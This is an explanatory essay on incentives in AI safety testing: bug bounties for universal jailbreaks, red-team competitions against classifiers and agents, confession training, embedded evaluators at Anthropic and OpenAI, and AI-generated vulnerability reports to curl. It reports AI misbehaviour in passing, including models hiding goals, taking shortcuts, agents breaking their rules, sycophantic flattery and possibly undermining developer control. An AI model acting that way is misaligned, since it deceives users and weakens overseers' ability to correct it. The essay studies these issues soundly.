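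OpenAI trains the same model to answer and to confess, so confession training could in theory make the answers worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by using an add-on for honest reporting that is switched off while the main model works. It also describes an earlier method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Those models then became more likely to admit hidden goals in adversarial tests, so training on small admissions may help with more serious ones.

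Developers will want to remove the faults that confessions reveal, but ML Safety Newsletter warns that using confessions to train bad behaviour away may make them less useful, because such training selects for dishonest models as well as well-behaved ones. If each admitted shortcut lowered the reward for the answer, the model would again be penalized for admitting it, as in Google's accidental run. It is safer to use confessions to find and repair the training tasks that reward shortcuts, so that the model gets less reward for cheating whether or not it confesses.

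## Bug bounties and outside safety testers

A model can't report a fault it doesn't detect, so AI developers also let outsiders attack or examine their systems. Some pay a bounty for each flaw, some offer competition prizes, and some bring in testers under contract.

| | Who pays | For what | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Usually the developer | A flaw that meets set conditions | Often only the developer, since hunters may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement |
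| Competition | The developer or outside sponsors | Being first, or finding the most | Usually the organiser |
| Contracted or embedded testing | The developer, or the tester's own donors | Examining the system, whatever the result | The tester or the developer, depending on the contract |

Bug bounty hunters are paid only if they find a flaw, so they have a strong incentive to report problems. Contracted testers receive the same fee whether their report is clean or damning, but they may want the developer to hire them again, as Gujarat's auditors wanted to keep their clients.

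### What a bounty hunter looks for

A hunter who works for money will search for a flaw only if

p × R > h × w + L.

Here p is the chance of finding the flaw, R is the prize, h is the hours it takes and w is the value of an hour of the hunter's time. L is the expected loss from a lawsuit or a banned account, meaning its cost multiplied by its probability.

The largest prize in the example below is real. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a "universal jailbreak" from $25,000 to $50,000. To win it, a hunter must get past the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons on a whole set of test questions. The other figures are invented, with the hunter's time worth $50 an hour:

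| Flaw | Prize | Chance of finding it | Expected prize | Cost of time | Expected legal loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | $50,000 | 10% | $5,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| The same, at the old prize | $25,000 | 10% | $2,500 | $4,000 | $0 | −$1,500 |
| Jailbreak for some questions only | $2,000 | 40% | $800 | $1,000 | $0 | −$200 |
| Flattery that encourages a bad decision (out of scope) | $0 | 90% | $0 | $500 | $250 | −$750 |

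The hunter would almost certainly find the flattery by looking for it, but has no reason to look. Legal risk can also cancel out a large prize. If the hunter in the first row faced a 5% chance of a $40,000 legal bill, L would be $2,000 and the expected gain of $1,000 would become an expected loss of $1,000.

Competition between hunters has a similar effect if only the first to succeed gets the prize. Suppose that a jailbreak exists and that n hunters each have a 10% chance of finding it. Each hunter's chance of winning is then

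(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / n.

With five hunters, each has an 8.2% chance of winning the $50,000 prize. That chance is worth about $4,100, just above the $4,000 cost of each hunter's time. A sixth hunter would lower its value to about $3,900, so no more than five will enter. There is then a 59% chance that none of them finds the jailbreak and the prize goes unclaimed, even though the flaw is there.

Many people hunt bugs for reasons other than money, such as curiosity or reputation. An academic may want to publish a paper, but a non-disclosure agreement can take that reward away.

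### Prizes and results

OpenAI has run several bounties for biological risks. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that could get GPT-5 to answer all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. An earlier bounty for ChatGPT agent had the same two prizes. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but reduced the questions to five. The program covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex.

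An all-or-nothing prize pays little for finding a serious but partial failure. If a prompt gets past the safeguards on any given question 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will succeed on all five questions 33% of the time and on all ten 11%. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes, but at its own discretion, so a bounty hunter cannot count on them.

The programme has since become permanent and private. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. In its announcement, OpenAI does not say how many people had taken part or whether anyone had won. It mentions separate bounties for other safety and security flaws, so someone who finds a flaw outside this programme's scope may still earn a reward.

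Anthropic has published more about two tests of its "constitutional classifiers", which are filters that block dangerous questions and answers. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months trying to win up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the filters also blocked many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised them and opened a new test to the public for a week in February 2025. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000.

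The next version of the filters was not secure, even though the first result could have been taken as evidence that the filters were. But the filters and the tasks both changed, so it is unclear whether opening the test to more people caused the different result.

Competitions can collect far more attacks. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report on one with a $171,800 prize pool, in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules across 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded. That is less than $3 in prizes per success, because many exploited weaknesses that were not hard to find. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

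About 3% of the attempts succeeded. That rate depends on how skilled and persistent the attackers were, and someone with a real motive can keep trying until an attack works, so it does not mean the agents were 97% safe.

### Bans, threats and promises of silence

People who test a system without an invitation may lose access to it. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen tested whether Midjourney, an image generator, would reproduce frames from films. It often did, and Midjourney banned him, according to an article he wrote with the psychologist Gary Marcus for IEEE Spectrum. Midjourney also threatened in its terms to recover money from users who knowingly infringed copyright.

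In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that companies' terms of service discourage honest safety research along with misuse. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon has to send much the same prompts as someone who wants to make one. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts (a technical one).

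Both promises reduce L in the hunter's sum, but they do not increase the prize. In the earlier table, the hunter would still lose $500 by investigating the flattery even if there were no legal risk. Like lifting a ban on short selling, safe harbours mainly help people who already want to act, such as academics and journalists.

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues propose a fuller system for reporting flaws. It would include a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect researchers legally, and a way to pass each report to other developers whose models may share the flaw. People could use these broad programmes to report a sycophantic chatbot, although the developer might still not pay them.

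Employees can have much more to lose than an account. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, according to the New York Times. After Piper's report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the agreement.

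Whistleblower laws now protect some of these critics. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or a manager. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, not outside testers. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it would not protect someone who complained that a chatbot flattered its users.

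The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors and their staff, so it could protect a hired tester. However, it protects people who learn of a breach through their work, so it probably doesn't protect someone who attacks a public chatbot as a hobby.

### Testers inside AI companies

Outside testers used to depend on developers to publish much of what they found. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that it reported such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". This left OpenAI to decide which findings were relevant.

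Some testers gained more freedom in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space and access to many of Anthropic's internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

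METR had been working at Anthropic since August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

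Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Redactions described as "narrow" can evidently still remove much of the important evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

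METR was free to publish its main conclusions and had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table at least lets readers see how much is missing, as would Dellarocas and Wood's proposal that eBay show how many customers had left no rating. The redactions did not necessarily make the report too optimistic, since METR says much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

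METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the text.

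OpenAI's arrangements with its four embedded assessors, announced in November, are more limited. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. A team of six from Apollo Research has four months to investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them.

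NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that OpenAI has not kept this pledge, but welcomes the pilots because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced the company to admit them.

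Limiting what a tester can examine can hide a flaw more effectively than redacting the report, because readers can see that a sentence is missing but can't see what the tester would have found in unopened records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore treats the right to explain the limits of its work in public as an essential part of the agreement.

Apollo has already used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. If Apollo finds no such behaviour, readers of its final report will know that this is weak evidence that the models are safe.

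### Whether it matters who pays

No known study shows whether AI safety testers' findings are biased by who pays them. The Gujarat experiment makes such a bias plausible, but its auditors probably had less public reputation to lose than AI safety testers do.

METR's example does not settle whether payment softens testers' criticism, because METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But companies have given METR access to their models and free use of them, and could withdraw both. METR has still criticised Anthropic, and Apollo has criticised OpenAI. These cases show that testers can object to a company they depend on, but readers cannot count the objections that testers chose not to publish.

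METR has also assessed models from DeepSeek and Qwen without those companies' involvement. Comparing these assessments with those it did in partnership with developers would reveal little about bias, because the models and METR's access to them also differed.

A fair test would resemble the one in Gujarat. A central fund could assign testers at random, with some paid by the fund and others by the developer, and ask both groups to examine systems containing planted flaws. If the fund's testers reported 60% of the flaws and the developer's testers 40%, about 100 planted flaws per group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five, assuming testers caught each flaw independently. The researchers should also keep the testers' working notes, because a flaw that appears in the notes but not in the report is one the tester saw and left out. The tester probably missed any flaw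 that appears in neither.

### When criticism becomes too cheap

A bounty can also attract too many objections. Suppose it takes five minutes to write a security report with an AI model, and a valid report earns $500. If the sender's time is worth $50 an hour, each report costs about $4 to produce, so it is worth sending even with a 1% chance of being right. If someone sends 100 such reports and the software's maintainers take an hour to check each one, they will spend 100 hours to learn about a single flaw. The sender loses none of that time, whereas the developers of OpenAI's code reviewer had to worry about losing users.

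This happened to curl, a free program for transferring data that is built into a huge number of devices. When its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of its bounty in January 2026, he said that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 had described a real vulnerability. Before 2025, about 15% had.

Stenberg had tried less drastic measures first, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned some of them, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming reduced the number of bad reports but did not stop them.

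Two months after the bounty ended, curl was receiving more reports and better ones. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, estimates that they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. Together these figures imply about six times as many real vulnerabilities as before:

2 × 15.5% / 5% ≈ 6.

Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only guessing, but it can't explain the whole improvement. People from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, so better AI tools are probably the main reason. People kept looking for flaws without the money, perhaps to get credit for a discovery or to show what their tools could do.

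Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that worthless reports to curl had practically disappeared since the spring, but that he could not ignore the new ones because they were usually accurate. In October about ten were arriving each day. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that all the key maintainers felt overloaded, so the project began handling all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, where more people could help. This also gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before curl releases the fix.

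In early November, OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches free software for security flaws, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, following the advice would have created the vulnerability that the report warned about. The scanner was right that a problem existed in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but right to call it a vulnerability in only 11%. People exaggerate too. Stenberg writes that researchers almost never understate how serious their findings are, so these reports are biased towards pessimism.

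Finding the bugs had become much easier than fixing them. Some of the scanner's suggested fixes were nearly right, but in most cases a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Almost two weeks after the email, 11 of the reported bugs were still pending. The maintainers had not yet started on another 23 that the scanner had listed as ordinary bugs.

Under this pressure, the maintainers have also narrowed what they count as a vulnerability. They increasingly classify far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, and Stenberg intends to reject more reports of flaws that would not hurt any real user. This may be sensible, but anyone who uses curl's official vulnerability list to judge whether the program is getting safer will underestimate how many flaws people are finding. Stenberg also says that curl may leave the scanning programme if the findings remain this trivial. The maintainers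 would then avoid the false alarms, but would have to rely on somebody else to report the next serious flaw.
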